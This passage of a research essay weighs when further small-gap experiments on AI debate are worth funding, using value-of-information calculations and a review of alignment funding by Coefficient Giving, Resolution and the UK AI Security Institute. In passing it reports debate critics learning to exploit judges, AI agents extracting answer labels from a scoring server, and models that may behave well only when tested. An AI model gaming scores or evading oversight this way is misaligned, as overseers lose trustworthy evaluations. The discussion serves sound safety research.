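If s is 15 per cent, a version of debate with no effect would pass this test about 2 per cent of the time, and one that truly adds five points would fail it about 2 or 3 per cent of the time. One that truly adds 2.5 points could pass or fail, which seems acceptable because both sides have agreed that such a gain hardly matters.

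The test would be cheap with open models. Elasky and colleagues estimate that 976 debates between Qwen models cost $58 and 988 consultancies cost $35, excluding the cost of producing the solutions. At these prices, a team that can find a thousand problems has no good reason to test on only 120.

### Turning the critic–judge condition into a forecast

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring their two conditions, the critic's lead over the judge and the judge's own checking, before using debate on a new kind of task. A developer who followed this advice would rely on a pattern they found in five pairings after they knew the results.

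That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. An irrelevant measure would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairings above the other two, and the researchers considered at least three measures. Also, if a judge adopts the critic's opinions, as the successful judges in effect did, debate's gain over the judge alone has to be about as large as the gap between the judge and the critic. The claim about how judges behave is therefore the riskier part of the explanation and the most worth testing.

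The error counts in the appendix imply that the critic led the judge by about 12, 16 and 19 points in the successful pairings. In the other two, it led by about 1 point and trailed by about 6, although the paper describes the last difference as only slightly negative. The data include no leads between 1 and 12 points, so a forecaster has to choose a threshold.

A new study could register the following:

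1. On 400 audit problems, measure how far the critic's accuracy exceeds that of a judge who sees only the solution. Count 10 points or more as an advantage and 2 or less as none.
2. On the same problems, run short debates and record how often the judge does its own checking. Count 80 per cent or more as checking and under 60 as not checking.
3. Choose twelve new pairings, three for each combination of the two conditions, and leave out any that fall between the thresholds.
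4. Publish the forecast that debate will bring a useful gain in the three pairings that meet both conditions and in none of the other nine.
5. Run the template's test on fresh problems for all twelve.

The forecast passes if all three predicted gains appear and at most one other pairing gains. Allowing one extra gain is sensible because twelve tests will sometimes produce a false positive. If exactly three of the twelve pairings gained at random, they would be the predicted three once in 220 times. With four random gains, the forecast would pass about once in 55 times.

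The design also separates the two conditions, which failed together in the original study. If debate helps judges who don't check, checking is unnecessary and half of the explanation is wrong. If debate helps no judge in the three predicted pairings, developers should stop using the audit to decide where debate is safe. Pairings that separate the conditions may be hard to find, since capable judges tend to check more, but the team could vary checking by giving the same judge different instructions.

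### Objections

A pre-registered plan can allow for models that change quickly. A company may alter or withdraw a model halfway through a study, but with an open model the team can keep an exact copy. For a hosted model, Vaccaro recommends recording the version and access date and archiving all inputs and outputs. The plan can also require the team to rerun both conditions if the model changes. A claim about a particular model will go out of date, perhaps before it is published, but a claim about any judge that trails its critic by 10 points can be tested again on next year's models. Peer review of the plan might take months, but a dated public registration takes about a day.

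Most research on debate should stay exploratory because, as *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) points out, much work on new methods is a search for settings that work, which nobody can specify in advance. A team can search freely on one set of problems, then register the best version and test it once on another. Recchia and colleagues' unregistered finding that two-sided arguments help when the chatbot is wrong is a good candidate for such a test. Researchers who pre-register report more stress and longer projects, as *Reproducibility* notes, though they recommend the practice overall. These drawbacks are easiest to justify for a study that a laboratory or funder will act on.

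A more serious objection is that supporters can set a threshold they already expect to pass. To guard against this, each side should register two probabilities of success, one if debate works at large gaps and one if it doesn't. If a supporter's two numbers are nearly equal, the funder should ask for a harder test before paying for this one. Critics could also choose the problems, within agreed limits. They have the opposite incentive, to make the test so hard that debate would fail it even if debate works at large gaps, but then their two probabilities would also be nearly equal.

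Finally, a team could run the experiment in secret and register it afterwards. The economist John Horton and colleagues asked what pre-registration could achieve with AI models, when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro answers that the low cost makes pre-registration more necessary, because nobody sees the discarded attempts. She simulated 2,430 versions of one experiment on whether models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. Depending on the version, a researcher could report a strong effect, no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Her template asks researchers to disclose their pilots, but a dishonest team could leave them out. Problems from contests held after the registration date are a better safeguard, because nobody can have tried the method on them in advance.

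## When is another small-gap experiment worth running?

Another small-gap experiment is worth running only if a possible result would change what somebody does. A funder whose confidence in debate is close to the point where she would start or stop paying for it can learn a lot from a cheap test. If her confidence is well above or below that point, one more test won't change her decision, however well designed it is.

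### What is information worth?

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) describes a method for calculating the value of an experiment before anyone runs it, called preposterior analysis. The method is to list every result the experiment could have, work out the best decision after each, and average the payoffs, weighted by the probability of each result. The experiment is worth that average minus the payoff from deciding now.

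The outcomes have to be valued in a common unit, but it need not be money. In one of their examples, the director of a clinic choosing between an old drug and a new one measures everything in patients cured. The main downside of a trial is then its effect on how many of its patients are cured. If the new drug has unpleasant side effects, he can ask how much higher its cure rate would have to be for him to switch.

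Ronald Howard showed in a 1966 paper (reprinted in Howard and Matheson, 1984, *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*) that the value of information depends on what one can do with it. In his example, a company bids for a contract without knowing its own costs or its rivals' lowest bid. The range of possible bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the lowest bid is worth 27 times as much as learning the costs. A company that knows the lowest bid can slightly undercut it or stay out, whereas knowing its costs doesn't tell it whether it will win. Howard calculated these values for a clairvoyant who reveals the truth, and no real study can be worth more than that, so the company should spend very little on refining its cost estimate.

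Two of the standard measures matter here. The *expected value of perfect information* is the average gain from learning the whole truth before deciding, and the *expected value of sample information* is the average gain from one particular study. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* also defines a measure for learning one unknown completely, which helps show where to direct research.

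Health economists use these measures to decide which medical studies to recommend. Minelli and Baio (2015), in *Value of Information*, give the example of a cancer screening programme. Analysts combine what is known about the test, the disease and the costs to work out whether screening is worthwhile. They then calculate which unknown, such as how often the test misses a cancer, is most likely to make that decision wrong.

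Even when more information on a subject would be very valuable overall, some research on it may not be worthwhile. *Does directly administered antiretroviral therapy represent good value for money* considers having someone give HIV drugs directly to patients in sub-Saharan Africa. Perfect information was worth about $492 million at the threshold used for judging value for money. Only research on the cost and effectiveness of this approach had any value, so better data on how the disease progresses or on patients' quality of life would have been worth nothing.

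By 2015, England's drug-assessment body, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), had promoted and used the approach for more than a decade. According to Minelli and Baio, research funders had used it much less and mostly set priorities by expert consensus. They also acknowledge that the results depend on many modelling choices. This is a greater problem for scalable oversight because nobody has the trial data that health economists start from. The calculation is still useful because it requires a funder to state what she would do after each result.

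### The worked example

Suppose funding a debate programme is worth +100 if debate works at large gaps and −40 if it doesn't, and not funding it is worth 0. These numbers are illustrative, like the probabilities from the section on updating. The funder in that section started with a confidence of 0.3 that debate works at large gaps, and a small-gap test succeeded with probability 0.8 if it does and 0.6 if it doesn't.

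1. **No study.** Funding is worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 40 = 2. That is better than 0, so she funds the programme.
2. **Perfect information.** She would fund the programme only if debate works, which is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 30 − 2 = 28.
3. **The small-gap test.** It succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.66. Her confidence then rises to 0.36, and funding is worth 10.9. After a null result her confidence is 0.18 and funding would be worth −15.3, so she declines and gets 0. The average is 0.66 × 10.9 = 7.2, and the test is worth 7.2 − 2 = 5.2.
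4. **A larger-gap test.** Suppose it succeeds with probability 0.8 if debate works and 0.2 if it doesn't. The overall chance of success is 0.38. A success raises her confidence to 0.63, which makes funding worth 48.4, and after a null result she declines. The average is 0.38 × 48.4 = 18.4, and the test is worth 16.4.

The larger-gap test is worth three times as much as another small-gap test because a method that fails at large gaps would seldom pass it. Both tests have some value because a null result from either would stop the funder from backing the programme.

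If the funder's confidence starts at 0.5, funding the programme is worth 30 without any study. A success in the small-gap test would make her more confident. A null result would lower her confidence to 0.33, but funding would still be worth about 6.7. She would fund the programme either way, so the test is worth nothing. A null result in the larger-gap test would lower her confidence to 0.2, and she would not fund the programme, so that test is worth 6.

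The table adds a third starting point, 0.2, which is about where the first funder ended up after three successes and two null results.

| Starting confidence | Decision without a study | Perfect information | Small-gap test | Larger-gap test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Don't fund | 20 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | Fund | 28 | 5.2 | 16.4 |
| 0.5 | Fund | 20 | 0 | 6 |

With these payoffs, funding breaks even at a confidence of 40/140, or about 0.29. A study has value only if some result would change the funder's decision. The small-gap test meets that condition only if her initial confidence is between about 0.23 and 0.44, and the larger-gap test only if it is between 0.09 and 0.62. A funder should therefore work out her break-even point before she reads any proposals.

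Working through the possible results in advance can also show a funder that her starting confidence was wrong. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a bettor who gives odds of 3 to 1 that the Democrats will win an election, then sees a reliable poll in which only 45 of 100 voters support them. Given how strongly he stated his earlier opinion, he should still bet on the Democrats at 6 to 4. If he would rather bet against them, he either overstated that opinion or has changed his mind. Similarly, a funder who claims a confidence of 0.5 but knows that one null result would make her stop is probably less confident than she claims.

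### Would several small-gap tests do instead?

Several tests can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. In Howard's example, learning both the costs and the rival bid is worth slightly more than the sum of the values of learning each alone. One small-gap success would not persuade the funder at 0.2 to fund debate, but two in a row would. A pair of independent tests is therefore worth 1.3 to her, although either one alone is worth nothing.

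This helps the case for small-gap work less than one might expect. For the funder at 0.3, three independent small-gap tests are worth 7.3 together, less than half as much as one larger-gap test. She would need fifteen to do better, and even fifteen would not be enough if the tests share models, tasks and assumptions. Under the rule of thumb from the section on updating, any number of tests with a correlation of 0.5 between them is equivalent to at most two independent tests, which are worth about 7.1.

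The comparison depends on how reliably the larger-gap test catches methods that fail at very large gaps. If such a method would still pass half the time, the test's value to the funder at 0.3 falls from 16.4 to 8.0. That could easily happen if obfuscated arguments appear only when debaters are much more capable than those in the test. The larger-gap test would still be worth more than one small-gap test, but perhaps not if it costs twice as much.

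### What the simple model leaves out

**Results go stale.** The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of model capability. The lead on that index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about five times during a nine-month study. Epoch AI also estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. At that rate, it would rise about 11 points in nine months, which is more than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

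The models used in an experiment can be outdated by the time it is published. The experiment by Kenton and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 models but came out three months after Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash. If there is an even chance that a result will no longer apply when the funder has to decide, and she will know then whether it still applies, its value halves.

An old result can stay useful after a new leading model appears. If developers use each generation of models to judge the next, both debater and judge improve, and a finding about a ten-point gap may remain relevant for years. Results with human judges are more likely to become outdated, because debaters improve while people stay much the same, so a gap that was realistic when it was tested becomes small compared with the current one.

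**Delay can make an experiment less valuable.** Suppose the funder waits a year for a result, and by then a working method is worth 80 instead of 100 because developers have already built systems without it. For the funder at 0.3, the small-gap test is then worth 0.4 instead of 5.2, and the larger-gap test 11.6 instead of 16.4. She can avoid part of this loss by starting the programme on a small scale while the study runs, provided she is prepared to stop it.

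Sequent, a new nonprofit for alignment theory, describes short timelines as the next two or three years. That leaves time for only two to four nine-month studies run one after another. If timelines are that short, researchers should run different kinds of study at the same time instead of waiting for each small-gap result before trying something harder.

A first experiment may produce software, tested instructions and people who know how to run the next one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* comes with public data and code, which should make it cheaper for other teams to test new judges on the same material. A small-gap experiment that provides no useful evidence can still be worth its cost if it makes a larger-gap experiment possible. But almost any experiment could be justified this way, so a funder should ask which later study needs the tools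 and whether the team could build them while running that study.

A small-gap experiment can be worth running if its result helps other people decide. The funder at 0.5 gains nothing from a small-gap test, but if she publishes the result, another funder at 0.3 with the same payoffs gains 5.2. The total value of a public study is the sum of its value to everyone whose decision it might improve, so governments and charities have good reason to fund studies that no single laboratory would pay for.

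These values are harder to add up if people dislike risk. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* considers departments of one organisation that share an attitude to risk but face different decisions. Ranking studies by how much they raise expected utility, a measure of satisfaction that allows for risk, can give a different order from ranking them by the most each department should pay. The two rankings are guaranteed to agree only if the organisation is neutral about risk. Teams that want to compare proposals should therefore state the value of each one as a price.

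A published result can also do harm if people misread it. Suppose a developer whose confidence is 0.2 has the same payoffs, and treats a small-gap success as if it came from the larger-gap test. Her confidence rises to 0.5 when it should rise only to 0.25, so she goes ahead with a programme worth −5 on average. Since the test succeeds 64 per cent of the time, running it leaves her 3.2 worse off on average than not running it. Free information cannot hurt someone on average if they update on it correctly, but readers of a headline about debate may not.

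### Which studies could reveal more?

The main alternatives differ in which failures they could expose.

| Study | What it could reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Another small-gap test | A practical fault that is already present | Failures that appear only at wider gaps |
| A test at a wider gap | Whether debate still helps a judge who is far behind | Tasks without an answer key |
| Several gaps in one study | Whether the benefit grows or shrinks with the gap | What happens beyond the widest gap |
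| Debate used in training | Whether debaters learn to exploit the judge | What a more capable model would learn |
| Human judges on hard tasks | Whether people can use arguments that defeat weak models | Whether their judgement survives training against it |
| Theory | An attack or a guarantee that applies at any gap | Whether trained models meet its assumptions |
| Replication | Whether an important result holds elsewhere | Anything the first study could not test |

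The choice of task can limit the gap, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Their judge could solve 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems alone, and even the model trained on the correct answers reached only 77.3 per cent, so the gap in accuracy could hardly have exceeded 11 points with that judge and task. Harder problems or a much weaker judge would allow a wider gap. Reward hacking came sooner when the researchers weakened their judge, which they would not have found by testing only the stronger one.

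A study that covers several gaps is often the best value because researchers can reuse the same problems and debates. Suppose the probability of seeing a steady benefit across three gaps is 0.7 if debate works at very large gaps and 0.3 if it doesn't. For the funder at 0.3, the study is worth 10.6, about twice as much as the small-gap test. Carro and colleagues used judges who trailed their debater by different amounts, with people and open models furthest behind. But the model judges came from different companies, and the researchers relied on general leaderboards to compare their ability. Judges of several sizes from one model family would give a clearer trend.

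Another experiment is worth running if it uses debate in training. Kenton and colleagues found that the main benefit of debate emerged as training went on, so a test without training would have missed it. A training experiment could also expose the most serious near-term problem, a critic that learns to mislead the judge. It would be even more useful on the tasks where they think debate is most needed, such as summarising what a coding agent has done, open-ended research, and weighing competing values. These tasks lack reliable answer keys, so a team would need planted errors or slow expert review to measure the result. That makes training studies expensive, but there is no good substitute for them when a developer is about to train on a judge's verdicts.

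Another small-gap experiment is worth running when it tests human judges on hard tasks. Model judges are cheap, but the results from Carro and colleagues suggest that they can be a poor guide to how people judge. The researchers collected only 507 human decisions, a tiny fraction of the number they collected from models. Each person judged only one debate so that nothing learned from one could affect the next, which is good practice but makes each observation expensive. Another thousand model decisions would add little to that dataset, but a few hundred people judging hard reasoning problems could change a developer's choice between human and automated judges.

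Sequent's founders claim that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a pseudo-proof is worth hundreds. They have an obvious interest in this view, but it has some merit. Obfuscated arguments are a problem at gaps that nobody can yet test, and a theorem could show whether a protocol prevents them. The founders don't aim to prove guarantees for neural networks. They admit that their proofs will cover simplified cases, and that an experiment could always add to the confidence a proof gives.

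A theory project may also produce no answer. For the funder at 0.3, the project needs a 19 per cent chance of finding one to match the 5.2 of a small-gap test, and a 59 per cent chance to match the larger-gap test. This assumes an answer would be as good as perfect information. A 59 per cent chance seems too optimistic for any single theory project over a year or two. For the funders at 0.2 and 0.5, however, almost any chance of an answer is worth more than another small-gap test.

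Replicating an experiment is most useful when somebody is about to rely on a result that might be wrong. The strongest candidate is Kenton and colleagues' finding that debate reduced reward hacking, because another team saw the critic exploit the judge. An exact replication would need Google's help, since the mathematics problems and the training algorithm are proprietary. Outsiders could try the same design with open models, which have been only four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. If debate failed with open models, the original result might depend on details of Google's training, and a developer should know that before copying the method.

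### The case for small-gap work, and the case against it

Small-gap experiments are cheap compared with the decisions they might inform. If each unit in the worked example stands for $100,000, a failed programme costs $4 million and, at 0.3, a small-gap test is worth up to $520,000 to the funder. A thousand debates between open models cost less than $100 in computing. Even after paying researchers for several months, the funder would get good value.

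When a small-gap experiment fails, researchers can usually find out why by reading the transcripts and comparing them with the right answers. A failure on a problem that no person can solve might teach them much less, because they could not tell whether the judge or a debater was at fault.

The best argument for small-gap work is that it reveals practical faults early. Kenton and colleagues learned that the critic could win just by writing more, and fixed this while they still had an answer key. Carro and colleagues found that when a group of AI judges were all copies of the same model, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. A developer planning to use a panel of identical judges could act on this finding immediately.

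These findings change how someone builds the method, a decision the funding example leaves out. A test can therefore be very useful to the engineer who has to choose the judges, even if it is useless to a funder who will support debate whatever the result.

However, Sequent's founders say that a shortage of experienced researchers is one of the things holding back new spending on alignment. Even a cheap experiment is then a poor use of researchers' time if they could have run a better one. Small-gap work is also likely to attract too much effort, because it is quick to finish and easy to publish. The faults it reveals are already present in today's models. Fixing them makes debate more useful now, but may also make it look safer than it is, since each repair removes a visible failure and we learn little from it about failures that only a more capable debater could cause.

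Laboratories building an oversight method should keep running small-gap tests as part of ordinary engineering, as programmers test software. It is harder to justify another stand-alone study that tests only whether debate beats a baseline at one small gap. A team proposing one should name the person whose decision it could change and the result that would change it. If the team can't do that, it should add several wider gaps to the design, or use the time for human judges or a training run.

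## How have funders and laboratories spent money after mixed results, and which rules would do better?

Funders have spent much more on alignment research since 2024, but they have rarely said which results would make them spend less on a method. The largest recent grant to an organisation that works on debate depends partly on hiring and computing needs, and its announced terms don't mention research results. When laboratories and nonprofits have stopped work on oversight, it has usually been because their staff or strategy changed, not because an experiment failed. The clearest case of researchers moving to other work because of a null result comes from interpretability.

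### Oversight in the largest philanthropic budget

In April 2022, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of this research (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), recommended $16.6 million for alignment projects that use deep learning. That figure comes from *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*, published by Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. Open Philanthropy's own total for what appears to be the same round was $15.7 million. Samuel Bowman of New York University was among the recipients under the heading "techniques for enhancing human feedback".

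Bowman's group worked on the 2022 experiments in which written arguments did not help judges, and on the 2023 experiment in which debate clearly did. It is unclear how much of the grant paid for either. But a funder with a strict rule to stop after two null results would have ended its support just before the group's first success. The 2023 experiment used a different design, so its success does not show that the earlier null results were wrong.

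Three years later, oversight no longer had its own heading. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) listed 21 research areas, none of them called scalable oversight, and the short descriptions did not mention amplification or weak-to-strong training. The funder planned to spend about $40 million over five months. It starred its eight favourite areas and said proposals in three others would face a high bar.

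Debate did appear under a starred area, control evaluations, which test whether misaligned AI systems could work together to evade human oversight. Open Philanthropy especially wanted such tests of "scalable oversight protocols like AI debate", so it was keener to fund attacks on debate than improvements to it. A study of how models trick their human raters would have fit another area, which was not starred and did not have a high bar.

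Open Philanthropy did not give the mixed results as a reason for this. It said that the list was biased towards areas its grant evaluators knew and that its priorities would probably change. It did worry that oversight protocols could fail as systems become more intelligent, for example if AI systems learned to collude without anyone noticing. That concern is theoretical and applies to wide gaps, and no small-gap experiment had prompted it.

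Coefficient Giving's funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants, according to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). He explained that better AI models had made safety experiments more tractable. He thought the main bottlenecks were now money and talent rather than a lack of useful ways to do the research.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this pays for oversight. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million, about a quarter of the figure in Berger's letter. The two figures probably cover different things. Transformer disclosed that Open Philanthropy was its main funder. If funders published their spending on each method, outsiders could much more easily see whether they had adjusted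 it to the evidence.

### $160 million for Resolution

Geoffrey Irving, first author of the 2018 paper that proposed debate, leads Resolution, the alignment theory nonprofit formerly called Sequent. In July 2026 Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, with $108 million as a base and $52 million conditional on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs". Resolution announced no condition about research results, although the grant agreement may contain an unannounced one.

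The sum is slightly more than Coefficient Giving spent on all technical AI safety research in 2025. The average grant that year was below $800,000, so this one is about 200 times as large. The funder confirmed it only six weeks after the first conversation.

This was a big change from the 2025 call, in which grants typically ran from $50,000 to $5 million and new organisations faced a higher bar. Entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence were one of three areas with a high bar. Resolution is a new organisation that aims to align superintelligence, but its approach might not have counted as entirely new, because debate isn't a new idea.

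Berger's letter suggests why the funder changed course. He wrote that people who expect powerful AI soon had predicted recent progress better than he had. He also thought that helping to create organisations able to absorb a lot of money could achieve more in the long run than expanding existing grants. Resolution argues that AI models can now make real progress on theory. So the evidence that influenced the decision was about what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, not about whether debate works.

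Hiring is a sensible condition for a young organisation. Resolution, then called Sequent, planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, and a funder should want to know that it can find them. But if Resolution hired well and concluded that debate cannot scale, it could still receive the $52 million, which would be reasonable if the researchers then moved to something more promising. Resolution describes its work as a portfolio of bets that could all fail, and lists scalable oversight as one of five areas, alongside learning theory, heuristic arguments, game theory and the study of models' personas. Coefficient Giving is in effect trusting Irving and his research directors to move the money between these areas.

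Sequent set a loose condition for its next round of funding. It had hoped to raise $100–150 million at first, and at least ten times as much later if it could show that it had successfully explored many lines of research in parallel. Resolution now says it will seek larger sums once it has demonstrated success with partly automated research. It hasn't defined success, and it would be better to define it before a billion dollars of funding depends on it.

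Resolution has kept Sequent's aim of finding obstacles to alignment as well as solutions. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, Resolution had nearly 30 staff when it was seeking a chief operating officer. The job included deciding how to divide capital between research bets and how to sustain a culture of celebrating negative results.

This is a good aim, but it may conflict with fundraising. A proof that no protocol of a certain kind can stop obfuscated arguments would be among the most useful things Resolution could produce, but it might put off donors who want to pay for a solution. Coefficient Giving could reduce the conflict by promising to count convincing evidence of an obstacle as much as a positive result when it considers another grant.

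### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. More than 800 teams applied. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. Total funding had by then risen to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, with £5.6 million of the total from OpenAI.

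UK AISI gave no figure for the share that goes to scalable oversight. Its research agenda contains many questions about debate, but the institute warned readers not to treat the level of detail as a sign of priority, since the detail mostly reflects what its teams and collaborators had worked on.

The institute used three of the funded projects to illustrate the range:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.
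- Economists at Yale and MIT are studying rules and incentives for AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget.
- Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the outcome of training easier to predict.

LawZero's project is the only one of the three that resembles debate. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* reports two more projects, a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system and a study of what data agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen received two years of funding to study whether models can tell when someone is testing them. That could matter a lot for oversight, because a model that recognises a test might behave well only during tests. Six projects out of 60 are too few to estimate debate's share of the fund, but they don't suggest that it dominates.

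In February, the British government promised a second round for summer 2026 in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. But the website of UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that the institute is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It gives no reason. Irving and other members of the alignment team that ran the fund have left to start Resolution, and their departure may have made another round harder to organise. There is no sign that disappointing research was the cause, and most of the projects had barely begun.

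| Money | Date | Sum | Place of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's deep learning round | April 2022 | $16.6 million | A heading for better human feedback |
| Open Philanthropy's call for proposals | 2025 | About $40 million planned | No heading; debate named under control evaluations |
| Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants, including those from the call | 2025 | $157 million | No separate figure |
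| Alignment Project | February 2026 | £27 million | Many questions in the agenda; no figure for the grants |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution | July 2026 | $160 million | One of five areas of interest |

### Which closures followed from evidence?

Ought ran some of the few experiments on whether people can split up questions and judge the parts. It then turned to building Elicit, a language-model research assistant, which it spun off as a company in 2023. Ought presented Elicit as a continuation of its work, because language models could now do many of the small tasks it had paid people to do, and a tool for researchers would show whether divided reasoning was useful in practice. The move was mainly a change of strategy, though the experiments may have made the product look more attractive by showing that people often disagreed about single steps. The question about people's abilities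 remained unanswered because the main organisation studying it had moved on.

The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024 had even less to do with results. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike said publicly that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities and that his team had struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic the same month to work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong training and automated alignment research, so the evidence had probably not made him lose faith in these methods.

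Google DeepMind made a different decision about sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Researchers hoped each feature would match something a person could understand, such as a topic or an intention. By early 2025, many interpretability teams were working on the technique.

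DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's internal activity, did better and needed much less compute. Training new autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. In March 2025 the team published these results and said it would give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team said the technique was not useless and would remain one of its tools, but that the field had probably invested too much in it.

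The team had not publicly committed to a threshold, so it had no failure criterion in the strict sense. Its decision shows that a null result can lead a team to reassign staff even without one. The decision was easier because the researchers had tested the technique on a task somebody needed done, against an alternative that took few resources, so the technique's loss was hard to explain away. The people who ran the test could also decide what to work on next, and dropping the technique did not threaten their jobs.

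Open Philanthropy had been moving in the same direction. Its 2025 call for proposals invited work on finding features inside models but asked for approaches other than sparse autoencoders, because these were already the most widely studied. A funder can therefore direct money away from a crowded approach before the results of a decisive test are available.

Scalable oversight has had one similar episode, when the finding about obfuscated arguments led Barnes and Christiano to shift their research. No funder announced a budget change in response.

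Researchers have seldom given debate a test like DeepMind's, with a practical task and an alternative that a developer might choose instead. One such test would compare how well a full debate and a single independent criticism find errors in code that a company is about to use. Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that the single criticism would do nearly as well. If it did, a laboratory could move staff from work on long debates to work on better critics without abandoning the idea behind debate.

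### Bets that fail for different reasons

Coefficient Giving says that it spreads its bets because it has no single theory of how to make AI go well, and Resolution is doing the same within one organisation. This helps less if the bets tend to fail together. If a funder backs four methods that each have an independent 20 per cent chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59 per cent.

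Suppose all four methods also need models not to hold back their best strategies during training, and that this assumption has an even chance of holding. Each method works with probability 0.4 if the assumption holds and never works if it fails, so its overall chance is still 20 per cent. But the chance that at least one works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or 44 per cent. Adding more methods that rely on the same assumption could not raise that chance above 50 per cent.

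Debate, amplification and prover-estimator debate may all struggle with arguments whose flaws nobody can find. The main weakness of weak-to-strong training is instead that the student tends to copy its teacher's mistakes. Containing or monitoring a model may still limit the damage if its training has gone wrong. A funder should therefore list the assumption most likely to make each grant fail and limit how much money depends on any one assumption.

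Resolution argues for keeping different bets together because it expects partial success in one area to fill a gap in another. For instance, learning theory might show which equilibria training can reach, and debate would then supply the reward. This could make both more useful but less independent. If debate works only with help from learning theory, the pair is a single bet that needs both parts to succeed.

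A funder can also use a portfolio as an excuse for never dropping anything, since it expected most of the projects to fail anyway. Applicants can add to the problem by describing the same debate project as game theory one year and as control research the next. Classifying grants by the assumption they depend on, instead of by field, makes this relabelling harder. The funder can also decide in advance that the weakest part of the portfolio will lose, say, a fifth of its budget at each review. Annual cuts would be too harsh, because which part came last would often depend on luck, but cuts every two or three years seem reasonable.

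### Releasing money in stages

Some funders already release money in stages. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, teams normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. At the end, the institute reviews whether the team has achieved the agreed outcomes. This makes it harder to take the money without doing the work. But a team can meet its milestones by delivering every experiment on time, and still learn that its method is hopeless rather than achieve a named result.

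The amount a funder would save by tying later payments to results depends on how good the test is. Suppose a $10 million programme studies a method with a 0.3 chance of working at large gaps. The funder can pay everything at once, or pay $3 million first and the other $7 million only if the method passes a test. The probabilities come from the worked example on the value of information.

| Plan | Average spending | Average spent on a method that doesn't work | Chance of cutting off a method that works |
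|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everything at once | $10 million | $7.0 million | 0 |
| Gate with a small-gap test | $7.6 million | $5.0 million | 6% |
| Gate with a larger-gap test | $5.7 million | $3.1 million | 6% |

Both gates carry a 6 per cent risk of losing something valuable, because both tests fail a working method one time in five. But the larger-gap test saves nearly twice as much. A funder who can only get small-gap tests should therefore use gates sparingly, or halve the budget after a failure instead of ending it.

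When funding depends on passing a test, researchers may choose tests they are sure to pass or tune their methods to the test. In an extreme example, Wen and colleagues' AI agents, which were judged only by their score, extracted the correct labels from the scoring server. The best safeguard is to pay for completing an informative test, whatever the result, and to use the result to decide which method gets the next grant. A team that loses then keeps its staff and can compete for other work. The funder should also hold back some of the test problems and agree on the test before paying the first instalment.

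A harder problem is that results can be slow to arrive. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that fundamental research can take years or even decades to become useful. Berger's letter gives an example, though not one of research. In 2019 his organisation gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, so a rule tying further funding to results after one year might have ended it. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people, and reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in the field.

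That example comes from a list of the funder's biggest successes, so it is weak evidence of how often patience leads to success. It does support guaranteeing part of a grant and putting conditions only on the rest, as Resolution's grant already does. If Coefficient Giving had tied $20 million of the conditional $52 million to a result, Resolution could still have hired its team and worked for years on uncertain theory. One suitable condition would be to publish an answer, positive or negative, on how often realistic research questions meet the stability assumption that prover-estimator debate needs.

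### A reserve for replication and null results

The Alignment Project scored applications partly on originality and asked for work that goes "beyond incremental improvements". This is a natural way to attract new people, but it puts replications at a disadvantage. A team proposing to repeat Kenton and colleagues' training experiment with open models would have scored badly on originality, however useful the result.

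Funders could fix this with a separate budget awarded without regard to novelty. Five per cent of the Alignment Project's £27 million would be £1.35 million, enough for three projects of average size. Many repeat experiments would cost far less than an average project. Part of the budget could also pay teams to write up failed experiments that they would otherwise leave unpublished, which would often take only a few weeks' pay.

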